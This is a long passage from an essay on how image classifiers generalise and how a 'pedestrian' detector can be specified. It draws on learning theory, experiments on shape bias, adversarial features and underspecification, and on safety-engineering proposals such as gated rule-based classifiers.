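Memorising doesn't work for images, because a car will almost never receive exactly the same image twice. If $H$ contains every class of images, then $\ln |H|$ is $|X| \ln 2$, and the formula requires about 69 examples for every possible image. A detector therefore needs a bias that connects the images it was trained on with new ones.

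### Rare road users

The error limit applies to an average, which can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of case. Suppose that wheelchair users make up 0.2 per cent of the draws. The probability that none of them appears among 741 examples is

$$
0.998^{741} \approx 0.23.
$$

If no labelled example shows a wheelchair user, the learner may output "human, upright and on foot", which excludes every wheelchair user. If this class makes no other mistakes, its error is 0.2 per cent, within the 1 per cent limit. It could also be wrong about every member of four more groups of this size without exceeding the limit.

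The developers could lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, which would raise the required number of examples to 7,403. A class that excluded every wheelchair user would then probably fail to fit the labels. But a group that makes up 0.05 per cent of draws could still be missing from the labels, and the developers may not know it exists. The calculation also treats all mistakes alike, so failing to detect a person counts no more than braking for a mannequin.

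The guarantee is also limited to the distribution that produced the examples. For the company that records only on summer weekdays, "pedestrian" and "daywalker" have the same error, so any guarantee for one holds for the other, but it does not cover either class at night.

Real driving data doesn't meet the theory's conditions even for the daytime. Successive frames often show the same person a fraction of a second apart, so they aren't independent draws. The scenes in nuScenes were also chosen to favour rare objects, so their distribution differs from the one a car will meet. Developers therefore can't put the number of images in a dataset into the formula and rely on the result.

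There is also a dispute about what the 95 per cent means. The theorem fixes the target class and covers all the samples that might have been drawn. Wolpert objects that developers have one particular sample and don't know the target. His objection is part of a long-running argument between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians. It matters here because developers who notice that their 741 examples contain no wheelchair users can't take 95 per cent as the probability that their own detector is safe. The figure describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, including those that contain wheelchair users.

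### Small allowed sets and large networks

The number of classes in $H$ enters the formula only through its logarithm, but a smaller $H$ still reduces the number of examples needed. When $H$ is infinite, theorists replace the count with the VC dimension of $H$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of cases that members of $H$ can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 16 for the set of all classes on the sixteen cases and 4 for the conjunctions.

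Sterkenburg derives a limited defence of simplicity from this. A simpler allowed set gives a better guarantee, so developers have a reason to state their assumptions as a simple set. Simplicity here is a property of the set as a whole, whereas the argument over whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" is about individual classes. He adds that prior knowledge limits how far developers should simplify the set, because the guarantee is relative to the set they choose.

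An extreme case shows why they need that limit. If the allowed set contains only "daywalker" and "traffic cone", the formula requires 369 examples, about half as many as for the conjunctions. On the company's summer recordings, the learner would output "daywalker" with a strong guarantee, but the detector would miss everyone walking after dark.

Large networks create the opposite problem. A detector with ten million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With the same limits, the formula gives about 22 billion examples for a class of this size. Developers train useful detectors on far fewer. The theorem doesn't explain their success, though their success doesn't contradict it, because it gives a number of examples that is enough, not the number that is necessary. Sterkenburg acknowledges that statistical learning theory seems poorly equipped to explain how deep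 networks generalise, though he thinks parts of it may survive in a better theory.

One reason, according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, is that many different settings of a network's weights may fit the training labels perfectly, and the usual training procedure tends to reach only certain kinds of them. We therefore can't predict which functions training will produce just by counting those the network could compute. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure rather than the allowed set, so it is hard to separate method from set in the way that worked for conjunctions.

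### Learning in the limit

In another branch of learning theory, called learning in the limit, a learner receives an endless series of labelled cases and may change its answer at any time. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right answer and never changes it again. For a general claim such as "every pedestrian is upright", the learner needs to change its answer at most once, because it can start with "true" and switch to "false" at the first counterexample.

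Until a counterexample appears, the learner can't tell whether the claim is true or a counterexample is still to come, and a car has to respond to people in the meantime. Barman and colleagues object instead, on Kripke's behalf, that the method assumes the words in the claim keep the same meaning throughout the series. When an annotator first labels a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, the learner concludes that the claim was false from the start. Kripke's sceptic would suggest that the annotator had earlier used "pedestrian" for a narrower class. The series of labels is the same on both accounts, so extending it doesn't help to choose between them.

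### The target concept

With learning theory, we can answer the prediction question only on average. A sample bound limits how often a detector's output will differ from the labels, but it doesn't determine the output for one woman in a wheelchair. In the theory, the answer to the evidence question depends on which classes the learner may use. The four labels are conclusive evidence for "human" if the learner may use only conjunctions, but they aren't evidence about the fallen man at all if it may use any class.

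The theory doesn't address what makes a label correct, because it takes the correct answers as given. Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* includes a target concept among its basic definitions, along with the set of possible examples and a fixed distribution, and defines error as disagreement with that target. In versions of the theory that start from a distribution over inputs and labels, as Sterkenburg's does, the labels are the standard of correctness. If annotators consistently left wheelchair users unmarked, a detector that did the same would have no error on them.

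The two teams mentioned earlier train identical detectors but disagree about people pushing bicycles. If such people make up 0.2 per cent of road users, the detector's error can be below 1 per cent by both teams' standards, and both can cite the same theorem to support that figure.

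## Which class trained networks actually learn

Learning theory can't yet predict which of the many functions that fit the labels a large network will compute, so researchers run experiments. They train a network on labels that fit several classes, then show it images that belong to some of those classes but not others. If networks' inductive bias reliably led them to the class people intend, the rival classes would do little harm in practice.

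### Cats with elephant skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so the label "cat" fits a class based on shape and another based on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures has a tabby cat's outline and an elephant's skin.

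They made 1,280 pictures of this kind from 16 everyday categories, such as bears, bottles and cars. They showed them to people and to four classifiers, networks that assign one class to a whole image. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each person saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither of the two categories in the picture:

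$$
\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}
$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The four networks scored 42.9 per cent (AlexNet), 31.2 (GoogLeNet), 22.1 (ResNet-50) and 17.2 (VGG-16). ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The same kind of network could therefore learn either class, and fitting the original labels hardly required it to learn shapes. Another test supports this. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, had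 the right class among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers trained and tested it on repainted photographs instead, the figure fell to 10 per cent.

The experimenters told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, which was fair because nobody has decided what to call a cat with elephant skin. The experiment therefore answers the prediction question without counting the networks' answers as mistakes. A car company, however, would have to count it as a mistake if its network didn't recognise a child crossing the road in a tiger costume as a child.

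All four networks date from 2015 or earlier. Recent work also disputes what the test measured. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that style transfer copies more than texture. Repainting a boat with the pattern of a chair, for example, also copies the chair's colours and parts of its outline. Clicking on icons may also have encouraged people to match outlines. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives more examples where the supposed texture contains visible shapes.

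Style transfer also repaints the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested networks on versions with the background texture removed. Ordinary networks' scores rose about as much as other networks' scores had risen after training on repainted photographs. Removing the background texture should make little difference to a score that measures how well a network represents shape, so some of the improvement after retraining may come from ignoring backgrounds.

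These objections don't undermine the difference between people and networks, but they make "texture" a doubtful name for what the networks relied on. The results from the researchers' 1,280 test pictures fitted both "uses texture" and "uses texture, colour and bits of outline", just as the networks' training pictures fitted more than one rule.

The retraining result has held up better as evidence that a network's bias is not fixed. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another attempt to produce a shape bias, using a training regime modelled on how human vision develops. If developers can make a network favour shape or texture by changing the training pictures, they need a reason other than the network's bias to prefer one.

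### Training on labels that look wrong

People can see both shape and texture, but networks also respond to patterns that people can't see. Changing a photograph's colour values very slightly in the right way may change a network's answer, even though the picture looks the same. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, and many used to regard these examples as faults caused by random quirks of the training data.

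Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different explanation. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image, scaled so that its average is zero. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for members of a class and $-1$ for everything else. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$
\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.
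$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change $\delta$ that an adversary may make to each image:

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.
$$

Some features help a network classify normal photographs, but an imperceptible change to the image can make them indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues argue that training does not discourage the use of such features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label and does not favour features that people find natural, such as a tail or a pair of ears, over other predictive patterns.

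To test this, they altered a photograph of, say, a dog imperceptibly until a trained network output "cat", then labelled the altered photograph "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their original labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

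| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered photographs, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising. If every dog is labelled "cat", everything a person can see in the training pictures supports calling dogs cats, and someone who learned from them would get normal photographs wrong. The network still got 43.7 per cent of them right. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Gabriel Goh found that the alterations added a small amount of visible information about the new class.

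A rival class can therefore consist of images with a certain pattern that people cannot see. On normal photographs this class overlaps heavily with "cat", so neither the labels nor a held-out test would separate the two. Networks demonstrably use such patterns, which cannot be said of "grue". Many networks may also use the same pattern, since an alteration designed to change one network's answer often changes another's.

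### Buckner's deeper riddle

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects this result with Goodman. Quine thought we prefer "green" because evolution gave us a useful sense of similarity. Buckner points out that this is only a practical reason to start from the similarities we notice, and doesn't show that predicates we can't perceive are unprojectible. The invisible patterns do support predictions about unseen photographs, which is what Goodman wanted from a projectible predicate. A learner with different senses might start from those patterns and do as well as we do, or better.

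His example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. In its first competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that such systems may depend on patterns spread across the whole protein that no person could grasp.

Buckner doesn't conclude that scientists should trust every pattern that predicts well, because such a pattern can be an artifact, which is neither noise nor a real property of the object but a product of the way a device or a brain processes what it receives. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light was in a scene but wasn't itself part of the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through one forest on his cycling route used to bring on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling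 through that forest on a sunny day, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

To tell artifacts from real features, he recommends finding out which of a network's design choices produce which patterns, and checking whether quite different methods find the same pattern. He also recommends intervening, because taking a migraine drug would remove the aura without changing the trees, whereas changing a real feature of an object should change other things about it too. He adds that whether something counts as an artifact depends on the investigator's purpose; a film director, for example, may add lens flares deliberately.

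Some researchers still think that adversarial examples are plain errors, and some of them are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted in a footnote that such bugs exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test for the first kind. If the invisible patterns are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. The paper concludes that they are not as useful.

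There is also evidence that the patterns are less alien than Buckner's argument requires. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Buckner himself mentions experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people pictures that looked like nonsense but that networks classified confidently. People did much better than chance when asked which label a computer would choose.

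The 43.7 per cent in the table is hard to reconcile with the view that all adversarial examples are random faults, since random faults wouldn't help a network classify normal photographs. But a feature can be good evidence for a class without making anything a member of it. Buckner reproduces a picture of a real stop sign with stickers on it that led a classifier to output "yield". The pattern the classifier had learned may have been an excellent guide to unmarked signs, but the sign with stickers still requires drivers to stop.

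The same applies to a woman whose coat has a printed pattern that makes a detector miss her. Changing the coat changes the detector's output but not whether she is walking along the road, so by Buckner's own intervention test the pattern isn't part of what makes her a pedestrian. Scientists can discover that an incomprehensible pattern correctly predicted how a protein folds and that their own expectations were wrong, because the folding doesn't depend on what they think. No such discovery could show that the woman in the coat was never a pedestrian. Buckner's argument is therefore good on the evidence question, but on the standard question the detector's output is an error.

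### Fifty networks from one dataset

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether each dataset leads a given kind of network to one particular class, as these experiments may suggest. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet identically except for the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The copies' accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs was almost identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points.

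D'Amour and colleagues then gave the 50 networks two harder tests. The first used ImageNet photographs with added distortions. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its earlier value. A network's accuracy on normal photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the distorted ones.

The second test used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two of the networks gave different answers 50.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24.5 per cent on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase came from low accuracy, which averaged only 25.9 per cent on ObjectNet, because two networks can misclassify the same photograph in different ways. But the networks' accuracies also varied more than random errors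 would explain, so some were consistently better than others with unfamiliar scenes.

These networks are old too, but D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger model that had trained on another large image collection before ImageNet. The copies' rates of disagreement on the same two sets of photographs were 9.4 and 25.3 per cent. The extra data and larger model made the copies agree more often, but they still disagreed more than twice as often on unfamiliar scenes.

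D'Amour and colleagues point out that a shortcut in the data, such as the snow behind every wolf, can't fully explain such failures, though developers often blame one. If the data favoured one shortcut, every copy should learn it and fail in the same way. Their copies failed in different ways, so the data must have been consistent with several functions, and the seed helped to determine which one each copy computed.

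The researchers found the same effect in medical images as in everyday photographs. They trained ten copies of a system that looks for eye disease in pictures of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these pictures than on the standard test. Two hospitals using different copies could have had noticeably different systems, even though the copies would have scored about the same on the standard test.

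The result makes it quite believable that two pedestrian detectors with the same training set would disagree about the woman in the wheelchair, although none of these networks was a pedestrian detector. It also counts strongly against the idea that the bias of real networks fixes the class, since a different seed can lead to a different class.

### Detectors in unfamiliar cities

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained pedestrian detectors on one public dataset and tested them on another. Caltech consists of ten hours of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons was recorded in 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table shows the miss rate, which is the percentage of labelled pedestrians that a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. It covers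 only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. The last two detectors in the table are general object detectors, while the others were designed for pedestrians.

| Detector | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 47.3 |
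| CSP | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |

A detector trained on Caltech missed 4 to 10 per cent of the pedestrians in Caltech's own test images but 37 to 47 per cent of those in CityPersons. If we treat each dataset as a definition by examples, the two seem to define different classes. The class the detector learned from Caltech's Los Angeles images leaves out a large share of the people whom annotators marked in CityPersons' images of European streets.

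Hasan and colleagues blame the small variety of people in Caltech, which contains only 1,273 different pedestrians compared with more than 19,000 in CityPersons, and detector designs that suit one benchmark too closely. Another possible explanation, which they don't suggest, is that the annotators had different classes in mind. To check the effect of detector design, they trained two versions of a detector on CityPersons, one with adjustments for pedestrians and one without. The adjusted version had a lower miss rate on CityPersons (15.4 against 24.1 per cent) but a higher one on Caltech (21.1 against 17.6 per cent). *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), a later study of the same kind, also found that general object detectors usually transfer better than specialised ones.

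Another of their results makes it unlikely that the European and Californian annotators disagreed much about what to mark. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on a large mixed collection of surveillance and street images, then on a dataset from 31 European cities. Without training on any Caltech images, it missed only 2.5 per cent of Caltech's pedestrians, fewer than the same detector missed after training on Caltech itself.

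People who looked at these datasets would probably have formed much the same idea of a pedestrian, but the detectors learned different classes from them. More varied examples made the learned classes more similar. This helps with detecting ordinary pedestrians of reasonable size, but a miss rate of 2.5 per cent is an average, so a detector with that rate could still miss every wheelchair user.

### Testing for a bias that someone can describe

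Developers want to discover before deployment whether a network has learned a rival class. One way is to specify the distinctions the network should respect, then test whether it learns new tasks in line with them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem and test which functions a trained model tends to learn.

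The tester first supplies a state $\phi(x)$ for each input $x$. Two inputs have the same state if they are alike in every way that should matter. The tester then makes many small training sets in which the label depends only on the state, trains a copy of the model further on each set $D$, and looks at its outputs $m_D(x)$ on new inputs. When the outputs are yes or no, the probe measures two things:

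$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{respects the states} &= P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \\
\text{distinguishes the states} &= 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

A model that always gave the same answer would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. Newton's theory explains those positions in terms of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, so the researchers used these as the state. The model did badly on a general version of the probe for such quantities. They also trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched its outputs. For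 five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include the distance between the bodies.

Results from the board game Othello show more clearly what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games written as lists of moves, and each then proposed a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. Here the state was the position of the pieces on the board. On the probe, all five networks distinguished different boards less well than untrained networks of the same kind. They tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They were trained to predict the next move, and the difference between such boards often doesn't matter for that.

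This is the most recent evidence here that high accuracy on held-out data can hide the wrong bias, though none of these models worked with images. The probe could in principle help test detectors. An engineer could make small training sets in which people share a label whatever their posture, then check whether the detector extends the label from people standing to people lying down. But the tester must first decide which inputs share a state. To test for "pedestrian", engineers would have to say whether a woman in a wheelchair and a woman on foot are alike in every way that should matter, which is what the developers were arguing about.

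### Making a network learn rival classes

An older method, DivDis, doesn't require anyone to describe the rivals beforehand. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several outputs, called heads, each a separate classifier. All the heads must match the labels, but training also pushes them to differ from one another on a second, unlabelled set of images.

Suppose every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. One function that fits the labels goes by the animal and another by the background. The unlabelled images include cows on sand and camels on grass, where the two functions give different answers. With two heads, $f_1$ and $f_2$, training minimises

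$$
L(f_1) + L(f_2) + \lambda\, I(f_1, f_2),
$$

where $L$ measures a head's errors on the labelled images, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last term, and $I$ is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled images. Mutual information is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help to guess the other's. Lee and colleagues can also add a term to stop a head from giving the same answer for every unlabelled image.

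The method favours heads that use different features by penalising mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled images. Rewarding opposite predictions would be simpler, but two heads can disagree on every image by using the same feature in reverse. Mutual information is high for such a pair, so the penalty discourages it.

A person then chooses between the heads. The program picks the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, the person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, one label on a cow in the desert could be enough. The person can instead look at a map of the image regions that influenced each head and reject a head that depends on the sand.

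Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every labelled waterbird appeared in front of water and every labelled landbird in front of land. On the group where each method did worst, two networks trained separately and combined got 34.8 per cent right, while DivDis got 82.4 per cent. With four extra labels, DivDis did better than two other methods with 128. Lee and colleagues also found, on a small artificial problem, that separately trained networks all used much the same mixture of features. Retraining a detector with new seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, can therefore show that something is unsettled without showing the main alternatives.

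DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity faces, where its accuracy for the worst group was 55.0 per cent. Another method reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers tuned it with group labels.

The method can only separate classes that differ somewhere in the unlabelled images. If nobody in those images is lying down, "pedestrian" and "quedestrian" match on all of them, and adding more heads will not reveal the difference. Developers could add recordings of people lying on crossings, but only after someone has thought of that possibility.

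Rare cases are a problem even when they appear in the unlabelled images. Suppose "person" and "upright person" differ only on images of wheelchair users, which make up 0.2 per cent of the unlabelled set. Two heads that had learned these classes would agree on the other 99.8 per cent, so their mutual information would be high and training would push them to disagree more often. The method is therefore likely to miss a narrow exception of the kind Kripke's sceptic relies on, unless the developers first collect images in which the exception is common.

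When DivDis finds two useful rivals, a person chooses between them. For the two teams that disagree about people pushing bicycles, one head might include such people in "pedestrian" and the other leave them out, if the teams' unlabelled recordings contain enough of them. The first team would label a woman pushing a bicycle "pedestrian" and keep the first head, while the second team would label her "cyclist" and keep the other.

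## Safety engineers' attempts to specify a pedestrian

Safety engineers would rather decide in writing, before training starts, which of the rival classes a detector should learn, so that anyone can check the detector against that decision. They have tried writing explicit rules for who counts as a pedestrian and restricting the conditions in which the detector operates, so that few doubtful cases arise.

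### What a training set lacks

Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that engineers may be unable to write the complete specification that ISO 26262 expects for software that perceives the road. Salay and colleagues agree, and add that a training set can't replace the specification, because it is "necessarily incomplete" and may not represent the inputs it leaves out. A written requirement, such as stopping at every red light, also applies to red lights that nobody has photographed. Training doesn't check the resulting model either, because it adjusts the model until it matches the examples.

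A larger training set would reduce this problem, but Salay and colleagues also suggest that perceiving a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car moves among people and has to use their categories, and there is evidence that rules define such categories only partly and that examples are needed for the rest. They accept that a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete. It covers every pedestrian, but an engineer checking an output against it must still decide who is a pedestrian.

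In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much the lack of a specification matters. They checked which of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still work, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the methods of each kind still apply if people can understand how the component works inside. With a specification but no such understanding, 97 per cent of the testing methods apply but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. A neural pedestrian detector usually lacks both, so at most about half of the testing methods and 26 per cent of the verification methods apply to it.

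The engineers' first recommendation is to avoid machine learning wherever a complete specification is possible. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be completely specified, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" could be specified precisely and programmed using lidar and radar. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, this is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that must hit one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person. It wouldn't have been enough in Tempe either, where the sensors detected an obstacle in good time but the software had to predict where it would go.

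### Two conditions and the cases between them

Where a complete specification is impossible, Salay and Czarnecki ask for the strongest partial one. This is a formal constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, though it may leave the output open for some inputs. For a yes/no class $c$, it can consist of a sufficient condition $S$ and a necessary condition $N$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x \text{ satisfies } S &\Rightarrow c(x) = \text{yes} \\
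c(x) = \text{yes} &\Rightarrow x \text{ satisfies } N
\end{aligned}
$$

The safety engineers' sufficient condition for a pedestrian is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet, whereas the 2017 paper had suggested 9.

They then describe a "gated architecture", in which a programmed classifier applies the two conditions and passes any case they don't settle to a trained detector $d$:

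$$
G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies } S \\ \text{no} & \text{if } x \text{ fails } N \\ d(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The table applies this classifier to some familiar cases, on the assumption that the camera has a clear view.

| Object | Meets the sufficient condition | Under 8 feet | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| man standing at the kerb | yes | yes | "yes" |
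| woman walking with a bicycle | yes | yes | "yes" |
| cyclist waiting at a red light, both feet on the ground | yes | yes | "yes" |
| mannequin standing in a shop window | yes | yes | "yes" |
| lamp post 20 feet tall | no | no | "no" |
| woman in a wheelchair | no | yes | left to the detector |
| man lying on a crossing | no | yes | left to the detector |
| traffic cone | no | yes | left to the detector |

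The sufficient condition doesn't mention light, so a woman standing at the kerb at midnight counts as a pedestrian even if every labelled image was taken in the daytime. This rules out "daywalker", which no number of daytime labels could do. The conditions don't rule out "upright person" or "quedestrian", because these differ from the intended class only in how they classify people who aren't standing.

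If the sufficient condition is "human, upright and on foot" and the necessary condition is "human", together they settle 10 of the sixteen cases used earlier to count classes. That leaves 64 of the 65,536 classes before anybody has labelled an image, whereas three labels left 8,192. The six open cases include the fallen man and all wheelchair users. But the actual rule uses a height limit, which excludes much less than "human" does, so the detector still has to classify dogs and litter bins as well as cones.

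The rule also makes the dispute about bicycles explicit. A team that follows the *DrivIng* scheme would have to reject the sufficient condition, because it classifies a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. That team and one that accepts the condition can argue about it before they train anything. If they had only labels, they could train the same detector without noticing that they disagreed.

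But both conditions have exceptions. The mannequin meets the sufficient condition, and Sultan Kösen, a Turkish man whom Guinness World Records measured at 8 feet 2.8 inches, fails the necessary one. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that each condition holds with high likelihood, yet the gated classifier does not use the detector when the rules have already decided a case. Misclassifying the mannequin would probably cause some needless braking, but the classifier would output "no" for Kösen even if the detector had learned to recognise him.

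In another, more cautious design of theirs, the car treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the detector has low confidence. This protects a wheelchair user if the detector is unsure, but not if it confidently outputs "no", which can easily happen with a kind of road user who never appeared in training.

### Recognising a torso

To make the sufficient condition precise, Salay and Czarnecki write it in first-order logic. Apart from a clause requiring $x$ to be an object, it reads:

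$$
\begin{aligned}
\exists\, l, l', t, a, a', h \in x:\ & \text{Leg}(l) \land \text{Leg}(l') \land \text{Torso}(t) \land \text{Arm}(a) \land \text{Arm}(a') \land \text{Head}(h) \\
& \land\ \text{Connected}(l, l', t, a, a') \land l \neq l' \land a \neq a'
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula requires the input to contain two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, with the limbs connected to the torso. It omits the standing posture, so the fallen man satisfies it although he fails the English version. It also doesn't require the head to be attached. These omissions are probably mistakes, but they show how easily a change of notation can change the class.

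Salay and Czarnecki themselves raise a larger difficulty, which they call the grounding problem. A program that receives an array of colour values can't determine whether the formula is true until something identifies the legs and the torso. "Leg" and "torso" are as hard to specify as "pedestrian", so the formula defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of four others. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a notation closer to images, such as a Deformable Part Model, which represents a body as parts that can shift relative to one another. People can inspect such a model, and a program can match it to an image, but developers still train it partly on examples.

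So recognising a torso does restart the problem. If all the example torsos belong to people standing in daylight, the examples fit "torso in daylight" as well as "torso". A part model that has learned "torso in daylight" won't find a torso on the woman at the kerb at midnight, so the rule won't cover her. The rule was independent of light only if its reader could apply the word "torso" at any hour, as a human can.

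Still, the new problem is easier than the old one in one respect, because the developers disagree about whether a woman in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, but it's hard to imagine them disagreeing about whether she has a torso. If the part model misses her torso, everyone will call that an error, and better examples may fix it. The regress of interpretations that troubled Kripke's sceptic would apply to "torso" as much as to "plus", but engineers who share a language don't need to settle it before they review a rule.

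Lidar can measure an object's height without labelled examples, once some procedure has decided where the object ends. But the height limit excludes very little, and a program can't apply the much more restrictive body-part condition without further training.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose invariants, which are changes to an input that shouldn't change the answer. If $g$ is such a change, then for every input $x$,

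$$
c(g(x)) = c(x).
$$

An invariant is a change to a picture that shouldn't change its label, such as moving the content one pixel to the right, adding snow, or altering the light. Developers can use invariants to make new labelled images from old ones, for example by using a network to add snow to a photograph and keeping its label. An invariant for light rules out "daywalker", and one for posture would rule out "quedestrian". Goodman argued that resemblance is useless until someone says which respects matter, and stating an invariant identifies one that doesn't.

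Invariants can conflict with other rules, though. Salay and Czarnecki say that a pedestrian should remain a pedestrian wherever the figure appears in the image. They also suggest using context, such as excluding figures in shop windows because they may be mannequins. If a program moves a figure from the pavement into a shop window, the figure is still a pedestrian under the first rule but not under the second. Developers would have to choose between the rules by thinking about who is a pedestrian.

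### Dictionary definitions and human performance

Engineers from aviation, rail and car companies had the same difficulty when they started from a dictionary. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". This excludes people in wheelchairs, so the engineers replace "pedestrian" with "person" in the specification to reflect what its writers intended. The dictionary then defines "person" as "human", which doesn't help much. The engineers conclude that one can keep replacing terms with supposedly simpler ones without ever reaching a fixed point.

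They add that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, and that it matters more for machine learning because the gap between a word like "human" and an array of colour values is so wide. This seems right. A programmer who implements "registered customer" also relies on ordinary words, but the program only has to look up a number in a file.

Their new wording is too broad for some systems, because "person" includes cyclists and drivers. It suits a system that should avoid hitting anybody, but not one that predicts different movements for people on foot and people on bicycles. A footnote in the white paper comes closer to the real issue by suggesting that the original specification may have been invalid rather than merely ambiguous. The phrase "a person going on foot" is fairly clear, and it is wrong only because the developers wanted to include wheelchair users. Delseny and colleagues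 therefore judge the definition by what the developers intended, which they could not have learned from a dictionary.

Delseny and colleagues recommend treating the dataset as part of the specification, alongside whatever explicit rules the developers can write. This is compatible with Salay and colleagues' view that a training set can't replace a specification. But Delseny and colleagues also want the dataset to be correct and complete, like any other part of a specification. Developers can't check the labels against themselves, so they need a standard from outside the dataset, and the explicit rules may not supply one for the wheelchair user.

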